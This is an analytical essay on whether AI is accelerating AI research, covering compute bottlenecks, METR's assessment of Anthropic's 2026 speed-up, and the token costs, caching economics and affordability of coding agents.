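Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function. If L is research labour, K is computing for experiments and the two have equal weight, research output is

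Y = [0.5 × L^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.5 × K^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how easily labour can replace experiments. When σ is 0.5, every exponent in the formula except the weights' is −1, so

Y = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/K)

As L grows without limit, 0.5/L shrinks to zero and Y approaches 2K. Unlimited researchers would only double the output of a laboratory that started with one unit each of K and L.

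| Research labour, with K fixed at 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1, as in the simple argument. If σ is below 1, it accelerates only if each discovery makes the next proportional gain easier to find, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

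Researchers estimated σ, which measures how easily computing and employees can substitute for each other, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. If computing becomes cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using much more of it per employee, the two are good substitutes. The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which means a company would use about six times as much computing per employee if the price of computing halved relative to wages.

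Their second estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two estimates conflict because they use different prices. The first uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell steeply relative to wages while companies shifted spending from staff to computing, and that looks like substitution. The second uses the price of an experiment close in size to the company's largest training runs, on the assumption that research needs experiments that large. Those runs grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. By this measure, companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on something that was becoming relatively more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

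The data can't show which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year.

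Even the first estimate depends on how computing prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1, when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. But a σ slightly below 1 is much less restrictive than one near zero. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would cap research output at around 300 times its starting level, compared with 2 times for a σ of 0.5. A company could see years of rapid progress before it got near a 300-fold cap.

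Another estimate falls between these extremes. Thomas Kwa guessed in a July note for METR (2026) that AI would double the overall pace of research and development once it made individual researchers about 3.5 times as productive. That is close to the σ = 1 column, where 3.5 times the labour gives 1.9 times the output. Kwa stresses that this is a personal opinion and that others at METR disagree.

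### Do efficiency gains make experiments cheaper too?

One reply to the objection is that better software also lets companies run more experiments on the same hardware. If a company halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

Whitfill and Wu point out that efficiency gains don't necessarily let a company run more experiments at the scale of its largest model. Suppose its research chips can run three such experiments. Doubling efficiency makes each experiment twice as powerful, but the company will also use the gain to train a more powerful model, so it can still run only three experiments at full scale. The reply therefore works only if smaller experiments remain informative.

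AI-made efficiency gains sometimes feed on themselves. If results from an experiment a thousandth the size carry over reliably to the full model, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed advantage wouldn't change whether the feedback loop accelerates. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting full-scale results from small tests, a shortage of compute would gradually limit their research less.

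Much inference work needs little compute for experiments, because an agent can test a kernel without training a model. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and they give inference as an example.

These improvements also tend to have low ceilings, because a chip's utilization can't exceed 100%. And as one part of a system gets cheaper, the other parts make up more of the remaining cost. If a model's cost comes equally from two processes and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls by 45%. Eliminating that process would save only 50%.

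Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can improve whatever has become the bottleneck. This seems the most likely pattern for inference. AI could rapidly use up the remaining gains in kernels and serving settings, after which further gains would depend on slower research into new architectures.

They also estimate how strong the whole loop is now, measuring AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, short of the fourfold gain the loop would need. But they think the gain per point has been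 rising, so it could reach 15% soon.

Another way around the bottleneck is to use the revenue from more capable AI to buy more chips and therefore run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already operating within AI companies, though it is slower than one that runs through software alone.

### Anthropic's faster progress in 2026

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR spent eleven weeks at the company, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

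METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

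METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. METR thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the result. If so, Anthropic has been getting more ability from each unit of training compute, which is a kind of efficiency gain. But the models may not have become cheaper to run, because a model can score higher by writing more tokens before answering, which makes each answer more expensive.

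A doubling of the pace doesn't show that r is above 1 either. When AI first takes over a large part of the research, effort jumps and progress speeds up whatever r is. If r is below 1, the pace would then decline unless the company kept adding chips or staff. Davidson and Houlden model the initial jump separately from r for this reason. One year of faster progress could be either this initial jump or the start of a sustained acceleration.

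Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is directly relevant to the objection about experiments, but outsiders can't check it because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

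The acceleration may also be narrower than it appears. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Software can also check kernel optimisations but not architecture designs, so the result is weaker evidence about that part of inference research.

### Time horizons and Anthropic's threshold

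In a second November report, Kinniment and colleagues at METR found that the capabilities AI needs for research were improving rapidly. Faster growth in time horizons would strengthen only the capability part of Tadepalli's loop, which already looked strong enough. Tadepalli's calculation used a doubling time of four to seven months, so a shorter one would raise the capability estimate unless research effort had also grown faster. The efficiency estimate would stay at about 1, because a time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not the cost of completing them.

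Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold in the public version of its August risk report, but called a higher figure plausible in the private version. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's July models posed low catastrophic risks but had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

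Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further after reading METR's assessment alongside Anthropic's policy. She said Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. The threshold concerns the overall pace of AI progress, so Anthropic could meet it without its models becoming any cheaper to run.

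## Why do agents use so many tokens, and what can be saved?

Agents use so many tokens because the model rereads everything so far at each step. In a typical coding session, about 95% of the tokens it processes are ones it has already read. Providers discount these repeated tokens, which makes the input for a 30-step job six to ten times cheaper. Better software around the model can save roughly another quarter, and more on long jobs.

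### The agent loop

A language model doesn't remember one request when it receives the next. An agent therefore needs a harness, which is the software that feeds the model its context and runs its tools. Fixing a bug might go like this:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request.
2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to open a file.
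3. The harness runs the command and adds the call and its result to the history.
4. The harness sends the whole history back, and the model chooses its next action.

The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. If the first request has s tokens and each step adds m more, the total input over n steps is

total input = n × s + m × n(n − 1)/2

The second term counts the earlier additions the model reads at each step, with one at step 2, two at step 3, and so on. With a 10,000-token start, 2,000 tokens added per step and 30 steps, the model reads 300,000 + 870,000, or 1.17 million tokens. Only 68,000 of them are new, and the rest are reread. Doubling the number of steps to 60 raises the total to 4.14 million, about 3.5 times as much.

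Real sessions involve even more rereading. *TokTier* (2026) analyses TraceLab, a public record of 4,265 coding sessions by 43 developers. In the median step with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model reread about 126,000 tokens and received 857 new ones.

Much of that history can come from earlier, finished tasks. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) studied ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. The text the model reread at each step grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a task. The paper estimates that starting each task in a new session would have cut energy use by about 60%.

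### How prompt caching works

Prompt caching saves the KV cache from one request so that the next can reuse it. If a new request starts with exactly the same tokens, the provider skips prefill for that part and processes only what follows. A change early in the prompt makes the cache unusable from that point on, because each token's stored results depend on all the tokens before it.

In the 30-step example, 1.1 million of the 1.17 million input tokens are repeats. If caching cuts the price of those repeats to a tenth of normal, the input costs as much as 178,200 full-price tokens, about 6.6 times less than without caching.

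The saving depends on the provider's prices. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a 25% surcharge for storing new tokens, which reduces the saving to 6.0-fold. The saving is larger on some newer models. It is 8.4-fold on Claude Opus 5.5, where cached tokens cost a twentieth of the normal price, and 10.4-fold on Fable 5.2, where they cost a fortieth. OpenAI charges a tenth or a twentieth of the normal price for cached tokens, depending on the model.

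The table shows what longer versions of the same job would cost at Fable 5.2's prices, assuming the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step and the rest come from tools.

| Steps | Input tokens read | New input tokens | Total cost without caching | Total cost with caching | Share spent on rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.17 million | 68,000 | $9.96 | $1.50 | 15% |
| 100 | 10.9 million | 208,000 | $89.20 | $6.22 | 34% |
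| 300 | 92.7 million | 608,000 | $747.60 | $30.50 | 60% |

Even with caching, a job with ten times as many steps costs 20 times as much.

Caches also expire. By default, Anthropic keeps a cache for five minutes after its last use. In the TraceLab data, the cached share of a step's input averaged 96% after a pause of less than a minute and 17% after more than an hour. On Fable 5.2, a 126,000-token history costs about 2.5 cents to reread from the cache and $1.26 to process again once the cache has expired.

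A harness that doesn't work well with a provider's cache can lose most of the discount on cached input. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran the same job on the same DeepSeek model through two harnesses, pi and Claude Code. The job cost $0.08 with pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. The provider served at least 92% of pi's input from its cache, but at most 11% of Claude Code's. That difference accounted for about a factor of nine in the 23-fold cost gap. The test covered only one combination of model and provider, and Claude Code usually caches well with Anthropic's own models.

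Cached tokens still take energy to reread, because the chip has to fetch the KV cache each time it writes a token. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that the engineer's ten weeks of work used about 250 kilowatt-hours, while a common method that ignores input gives about 10. Nobody has checked either method against measured energy use at such long contexts. The higher estimate relies on a formula fitted to dense models, so it may be far too high for designs like DeepSeek's, whose caches are hundreds of times smaller.

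Smaller caches might also help explain the larger discounts on cached tokens. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for them with Fable 5, and a fortieth with versions 5.1 and 5.2. It doesn't explain the change, which could also be a commercial decision.

### How agents compare with chatbots

In April 2026, Bai, Huang and colleagues published *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money*, the most detailed study of agents' token use. They ran eight models four times each on the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using the same harness. On average, a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question, and most of the extra tokens were input.

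These ratios compare different jobs. The agent has to find and fix a bug in a real project, while the single question is about a short piece of code. The study therefore shows how much more computing people use when they hand over a whole task, but not how much an agent wastes.

Some of the extra tokens seem to be wasted. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents more often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Models also tended to use more tokens on tasks that none of them could solve. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens per task, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more.

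Agents are also poor at predicting their own token use. When Bai and colleagues asked each model for an estimate before it started, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and the estimates were usually too low.

### How much do repeated runs vary?

Bai and colleagues report that two runs of the same task can differ 30-fold in token use. *Can your AI agent be cheaper* (Smékal, August 2026) reports a typical spread of only 1.34-fold. The two results are closer than they look because the first describes how much runs can differ and the second describes how much they typically do.

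The 30-fold figure is an extreme among 4,000 combinations of task and model. On average, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Smékal's 1.34 is a geometric standard deviation, so about two-thirds of runs cost between 1/1.34 and 1.34 times the typical amount. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to Bai and colleagues' twofold average.

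Smékal's choice of tasks may explain the remaining gap. He tested one model, Kimi K3, on five tasks, and it solved four of them at least 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that costs varied most on expensive tasks, which models are also less likely to solve.

Across 2,700 runs, Smékal also measured how the wording of a task affects its cost. Cutting a full specification down to a short description of what the user needs raised the cost by 29.7%, with a 90% interval of 5% to 59%. The increase was 13% on one task and 115% on another. Removing a single section of the specification usually made little difference, though agents took about 7% more steps without concrete examples of correct behaviour.

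The model's effort setting mattered much more. An average run cost $0.12 at low effort and $0.56 at maximum. Most of that extra spending is unnecessary on tasks the model nearly always solves.

The studies also differ on which tokens cost the most. In Smékal's runs, output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, and cached input was about 35% of the cost. In the TraceLab data, cached input was 59.5% of the cost. Much of the difference is probably because Smékal's tasks typically took 12 to 38 steps, while real sessions often run much longer, and the share of cost spent on rereading cached input rises with each step.

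### What a better harness can save

OpenAI's July account of GPT-5.6 describes four ways its harness limits rereading:

- **Tools on demand.** The harness loads the description of a tool only when the model needs it.
- **Capped output.** A tool can add at most 10,000 tokens to the history at a time, unless the model asks for a different limit.
- **Append-only history.** New messages go at the end, so the cached part stays valid.
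- **Fixed tool order.** Tools always appear in the same order, because reordering them would change the start of the prompt.

OpenAI doesn't say how much each one saves, but the worked example shows why a cap matters. Suppose a command at step 5 returns a 50,000-token log. Without the cap, the history gains an extra 40,000 tokens, which the provider stores once and the model rereads 24 times. The extra tokens raise the input bill for the whole job by 75%, counting the storage surcharge and rereading at a tenth of the normal price.

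*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four harnesses on 100 programming tasks. The simplest gave the model no general instructions and little more than a command line. It succeeded about as often as Claude Code and Codex, which often cost twice as much. Claude Code starts with about 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, compared with 240 for the simplest harness. Removing these instructions would save tokens, but many of them make the agent more pleasant to use.

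Park and colleagues then tested five ways to save tokens on existing harnesses. Together, the five methods cut costs by an average of 23%, while accuracy fell about 3%. Costs fell 33% for runs of more than a million tokens but only 7% for runs under 100,000, and they rose for between 17% and 29% of tasks.

The most effective method was an index that let the agent find documents with a single query. It cut the cost of document searches by 32% with OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna model. The agent rarely used the index for programming, where savings were smaller overall. Asking Luna to make several tool calls at once reduced the number of steps by 19% but raised the cost by 2%, because Luna also made unnecessary calls.

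### Why deleting old text can raise the bill

Most of the text in an agent's history is never useful again. Park and colleagues found that agents later used only 27% of the tokens that tools returned. But deleting the rest changes the prompt, so the provider has to process everything after the deletion again and charges full price for it.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, give a rule for when a deletion pays for itself:

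R × c × B > (1 − c) × L

B is the number of tokens deleted, L is the number after them, R is the number of requests still to come, and c is the price of a cached token as a share of the normal price. Suppose an agent deletes 1,000 tokens followed by 5,000 others. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the deletion saves the equivalent of 100 full-price tokens per request but costs 4,500 immediately, so it takes 45 more requests to break even. At Fable 5.2's discount, it would take 195. A harness therefore saves less by deleting old text as cached tokens get cheaper.

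Yang and colleagues tested this on open-weight models. One common method, keeping only the ten most recent tool results, cut costs by 19% to 36% when cached tokens cost the same as new ones, but raised costs by 38% to 116% when cached tokens cost a tenth as much. Some agents also took extra steps to recover missing information. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38% of the tokens from tool results raised the bill by 7% because of such extra steps.

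Deleting text can still produce a net saving if the harness chooses the right moment. Park and colleagues trained a small program to predict which lines the agent would need again and how many steps remained. It waited until enough useless text had built up to make a deletion worthwhile, and it saved 12% on programming tasks. Shortening a tool result before it enters the history is safer for the cache because the result hasn't been cached yet.

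### Sending easy steps to cheaper models

Many steps, such as converting a list into a standard format, don't need the best model. *AgentRouter* (2026) describes a system that chooses a model for each step. It cut costs by 72% across 2,400 agent runs, while quality fell by less than 3%.

The saving depends on which models the harness switches between, because one model can't use another's cache. At step 20 of the worked example, the history is 48,000 tokens. Fable 5.2 has most of it cached and can do the step for about 5 cents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is listed at a quarter of Fable's price, but it would have to process the whole history from scratch, which would cost about 10 cents. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, could do the step for half a cent.

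A cheap model's mistakes can also be expensive. *Agentic Routing* (2026) warns that a step that saves money can create extra work later, so a harness should base each choice on the cost of the whole task.

An agent can also give part of the job to a separate agent with its own short history, so that the main agent receives only a summary and never has to reread the details. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) combined this with smaller sets of tools and the ability to change the setup during a task. On a test of general assistant tasks, using a small DeepSeek model, the combined system cost 36% less per task than a standard agent loop, and its success rate was 11 percentage points higher.

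### Can a new harness cut costs by 41%?

Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, report that replacing only the harness cut the average cost of a task by 41%, from $0.21 to $0.12. They ran 22 office tasks on six models. Token use fell by 38%, and costs fell by 33% to 61%, depending on the model. The average quality score changed little, from 0.78 to 0.81.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers work for Writer, which sells the new harness, and they compared it with the company's old one, which they ran only once. The tasks were also short, averaging 14,200 tokens with the old harness, while a single step of a real coding session can involve nearly ten times as many. On the most expensive task, a multi-step research task, the cost fell by 46% but the quality score dropped from 0.80 to 0.60.

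The dollar figures are hard to reconcile with the token counts. At $0.21 for 14,200 tokens, the cost is about $15 per million, which is the output price of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six models. But most of an agent's tokens are input, which costs much less. The 38% fall in tokens is therefore more reliable than the 41% fall in cost. Ali and colleagues also calculated costs without cache discounts, so the saving on an actual bill could be quite different.

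### Fewer steps

Most harness improvements, such as capping tool output or fixing caching, are one-time savings. Park and colleagues' 23% saving is a 1.3-fold gain in efficiency, equal to about three months of algorithmic progress at the rate of threefold a year.

Taking fewer steps could save more because it reduces both output and rereading. In the 300-step example, an agent that finished in 150 steps would cost $10.79 instead of $30.50, a saving of 65%. Models already differ widely in this respect. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and a gap remained on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved. GPT-5 opened fewer files and returned to the same ones less often. Developers can keep reducing the number of steps through training, though each task needs some minimum number.

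## Are the most capable agents becoming unaffordable?

The most capable agents cost more per task than their predecessors, largely because they take on longer tasks, but they don't seem to be getting more expensive relative to human labour for the same work. In METR's public data, a successful run near the limit of a model's ability typically costs about 3% as much as human labour. Failed attempts, and the human time needed to spot them, threaten affordability more than token prices do.

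### Ord's hourly cost

The worry that the most capable agents are becoming unaffordable comes mainly from Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), he calculated an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of attempting a task at the model's time horizon by that horizon. The horizon is measured in the hours a person would need, so an agent that spends $40 on a two-hour task costs $20 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes. If horizons and costs both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same, but if costs grow faster than horizons, agents become less competitive with people.

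Ord used a METR chart of the time horizon each model reaches at different budgets. METR's spending totals were unsuitable because it runs each model until performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point, so they include a lot of unnecessary spending. The chart's curves rise quickly and then flatten, much as METR (2026) later found on optimisation problems. Ord read the lowest hourly cost off each curve, then looked at how the cost changed as the model approached its limit.

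| Model | Lower hourly cost | Hourly cost near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13, for 45-minute tasks | $120, for 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, for 1.5-hour tasks |

A human software engineer on the same chart cost $120 an hour. GPT-5's figures imply a budget of about $10 for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour one, so a horizon 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much.

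Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend. But he had data on only a few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an unusually expensive model. Ord thought the true costs of o3 and GPT-5 might be several times lower. By February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he described his result as "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

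### What a successful run costs

A higher cost per task isn't a problem if the agent does proportionally more work. Suppose last year's agent spent $3 on a one-hour task and this year's spends $30 on a ten-hour task. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but each agent costs 2.5% as much as a person paid $120 an hour to do the same task. Epoch AI credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that human cost is the relevant comparison. Longer tasks can't explain all of the increase, though, because the cost of running the best model has also risen on benchmarks whose questions stay the same.

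In a 2026 forum post, a critic of Ord's argument made this comparison using METR's public data on individual runs. For each model, the critic took the successful runs on tasks within roughly 25% of the model's time horizon and divided the cost of each run by the cost of human labour. The median ratio was around 3% for current frontier models, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among successful runs, the ratio was also no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones.

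The critic also tested what would happen if users refused to pay more than a set share of the human cost. An "affordable" time horizon is the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within the cap. Its calculation multiplies two fitted curves:

chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success costs less than the cap

The first curve falls as tasks get longer, while the second rises because successful runs on long tasks tend to be cheap relative to human labour. With spending capped at between a quarter and a thirty-second of human cost, the affordable horizon still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. Tighter caps shortened horizons somewhat and excluded some models, but hardly slowed the trend.

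### Why the two estimates disagree

The critic found that GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29. Ord's reading of the same model's curve implies that a horizon in that range requires a budget of more than $10.

The gap arises because METR fits the time horizon to tasks of every length. An agent might spend $2 on a two-hour task and $20 on an eight-hour task. A $2 limit per task would stop all its eight-hour runs early, and they would count as failures. Raising the limit to $20 would let some succeed, which might lift the fitted horizon from 1.5 hours to 2. Ord would then divide $20 by two hours and get $10 an hour, although the agent completes two-hour tasks for $1 an hour.

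In the critic's data, most of GPT-5's gains above $10 did come from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's method overstated the typical hourly cost of a successful run by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it could also create a false trend or hide a real one.

The objection seems right for anyone deciding whether to give an agent a two-hour job. Ord's budgets still describe how much spending METR had to allow for a model to reach its full measured horizon. But the capped results suggest that horizons would have grown about as quickly without the expensive runs.

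### Are the successful runs typical?

The 3% figure leaves out failures. If p is the chance of success, a buyer pays for (1 − p)/p failed runs, on average, for each success:

cost per success = cost of a successful run + (1 − p)/p × cost of a failed run

At the time horizon, p is 50%, so there is one failure for each success. If failures cost the same as successes, the total is 6% of human cost. If they cost five times as much, it is 18%. Failures would have to cost about 32 times as much as successes for the agent to be as expensive as a person.

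Failures do sometimes cost more, especially for o1-preview, o1 and o3. Including them raised those models' costs but didn't produce an upward trend.

The caps are another way to limit the cost of failures. If a user stops every run once it has cost a thirty-second of the human price, and at least half of the runs succeed, the average cost per success is at most a sixteenth of the human price, or about 6%. This assumes that the fitted curves are accurate and that recognising a failure costs nothing.

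Successful runs may also be on unusually easy tasks, since an agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks probably completes the half that needs the least work. This makes the 3% figure less reliable than the absence of a trend, because the selection is similar for every model at its own horizon. The critic repeated the comparison at the 80% horizon, where the selection is weaker. Agents still cost less than people, though o1 and o1-preview were noticeably more expensive than the rest.

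The costs are also partly guesswork, because the data give only the total tokens in each run and the critic priced them at the average of the input and output rates. This could overstate costs considerably, since agents mostly reread cached input, which costs much less. However, the approximation was judged reasonable when checked against a few runs with recorded costs. The software around the models also varied.

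The comparison may make agents look cheaper relative to people than they are. METR warns that its human times are closer to those of a new hire or an outside contractor than to those of someone who knows the project. If an experienced employee could do a task in a third of the time, the agent would cost 9% as much as the employee, not 3%. METR's tasks are also clearly specified and easy to score, and agents do worse on messier work.

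### Does reinforcement learning raise the cost of every answer?

Ord's other argument concerns training with reinforcement learning, which improves the answers a model gives at a fixed length and also teaches it to make good use of much longer reasoning. Ord (2025) estimated that longer reasoning accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the total gains on three benchmarks.

A developer pays for training once but pays for longer outputs every time someone uses the model. Suppose a developer could get the same improvement by spending $100 million more on training or by tripling the length of its answers, which now cost one cent each. Tripling the length would be cheaper over a billion answers, where it adds $20 million, but not over 100 billion, where it adds $2 billion.

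Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning gives poor returns, which weakens the case for investing in training, even for a popular model. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show how scores on a mathematics contest changed as the company separately increased the computing used for inference and for reinforcement learning. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning.

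Both lines are roughly straight when each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computing by ten. If the training line is half as steep, it needs twice as many tenfold steps to produce the same gain:

increase in training compute = (increase in inference compute)²

Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference therefore takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, and matching the gain from 3 times as much inference takes about 10 times as much. Ord found the second ratio in later comparisons. He believes o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance.

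The 10,000-fold figure is approximate. At 33 points for each 100-fold increase, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times as much training. In a chart from OpenAI's o3 launch, the score rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,400 times as much for a 60-point gain.

Companies could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning initially used very little computing. If it uses 1% as much as pretraining, the earlier stage of training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once the two stages use equal amounts, as xAI suggested they did for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over and that further progress would rely more on longer, costlier outputs.

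He later said he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026, so the rapid growth in time horizons through 2026 doesn't contradict his forecast. He had also said that METR's measurements might keep rising partly because of higher inference spending, since the measurements take little account of cost.

### How long does a new ability stay expensive?

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agrees with Ord that longer reasoning often improves results more efficiently than more reinforcement learning, and that the hardest new tasks require long outputs. But it disagrees about how long the cost stays high. Ord compared models that were among the best when they came out, so his analysis couldn't show how much cheaper the same ability became afterwards.

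Epoch AI gives the example of replicating the web interface of a complex economic model, which costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. If costs fall tenfold a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate at the time, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

An ability that is ten times too expensive becomes affordable in 12 months if its price falls tenfold a year, or in 17 months if it falls fivefold. Ord also expected buyers to have to wait for prices to fall, so the disagreement is largely about whether the wait will grow. If the hourly cost of the best agents tripled every year while the cost of existing abilities fell tenfold, each year's new abilities would take almost six months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. If the best agents keep costing the same fraction of the cost of human labour, the wait doesn't grow. The critic's data fit this second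 case better.

Epoch AI also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning too limited to support the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the o1 charts, and there are only a few data points. Training methods have also probably improved. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computing as an older one. Doubling the slope in Ord's comparison would cut his estimate from 10,000 to 100, making training as productive as inference. The study Epoch AI cites shows that the ratio can change, but it used far less computing than o1 or o3 did, so it doesn't establish the current ratio.

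Newer models also complete tasks that older ones couldn't do at any price. In a July note on measuring AI ability, METR (2026) quotes McFadyen and colleagues, who analysed inference spending and found that new generations of models improved mainly by completing more kinds of task, more reliably, rather than by using fewer tokens. Reliability has a large effect on cost because buyers also pay for failed attempts.

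### How failures multiply the cost of long tasks

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a human would take. If the agent's chance of success halves every h hours, it completes a task of t hours with probability 2^(−t/h), and h is its time horizon.

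With independent attempts, it takes an average of 2^(t/h) tries to get one success. If each attempt costs c dollars per hour of human task time, then

cost per success = c × t × 2^(t/h)

Suppose c is $5, or about 4% of a $120 hourly wage. An agent with a two-hour horizon, typical of a leading model in mid-2025, needs an average of 256 attempts to complete a 16-hour task. At $80 per attempt, the total is about $20,500. An agent with a 27-hour horizon, the longest METR reported for a public model in November 2026, needs an average of 1.5 attempts, which cost about $121. Paying a person to do the same task would cost $1,920.

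In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting Gus Hamilton's finding that agents become less likely to fail as a task continues. In Hamilton's model, the chance of success is 2^(−(t/h)^k), where t is the task's length and h is the horizon, the length at which the chance of success is 50%. A constant failure rate corresponds to k = 1, but estimates for agents cluster around 0.6. For people, k is about 0.37, so a person with the same horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

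The table compares the two models at $5 an hour.

| Task length | Person at $120 an hour | h = 2, constant failure rate | h = 2, declining rate | h = 27, constant failure rate | h = 27, declining rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $240 | $20 | $20 | $11 | $12 |
| 8 hours | $960 | $640 | $197 | $49 | $56 |
| 16 hours | $1,920 | $20,500 | $890 | $121 | $133 |
| 40 hours | $4,800 | $210 million | $13,100 | $558 | $481 |

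The enormous costs depend on the assumed failure rate for tasks far beyond the horizon, where there is little data. With the two-hour horizon, changing the model makes the 16-hour task cheaper than a person instead of ten times as expensive. METR's own S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and makes very long tasks even cheaper.

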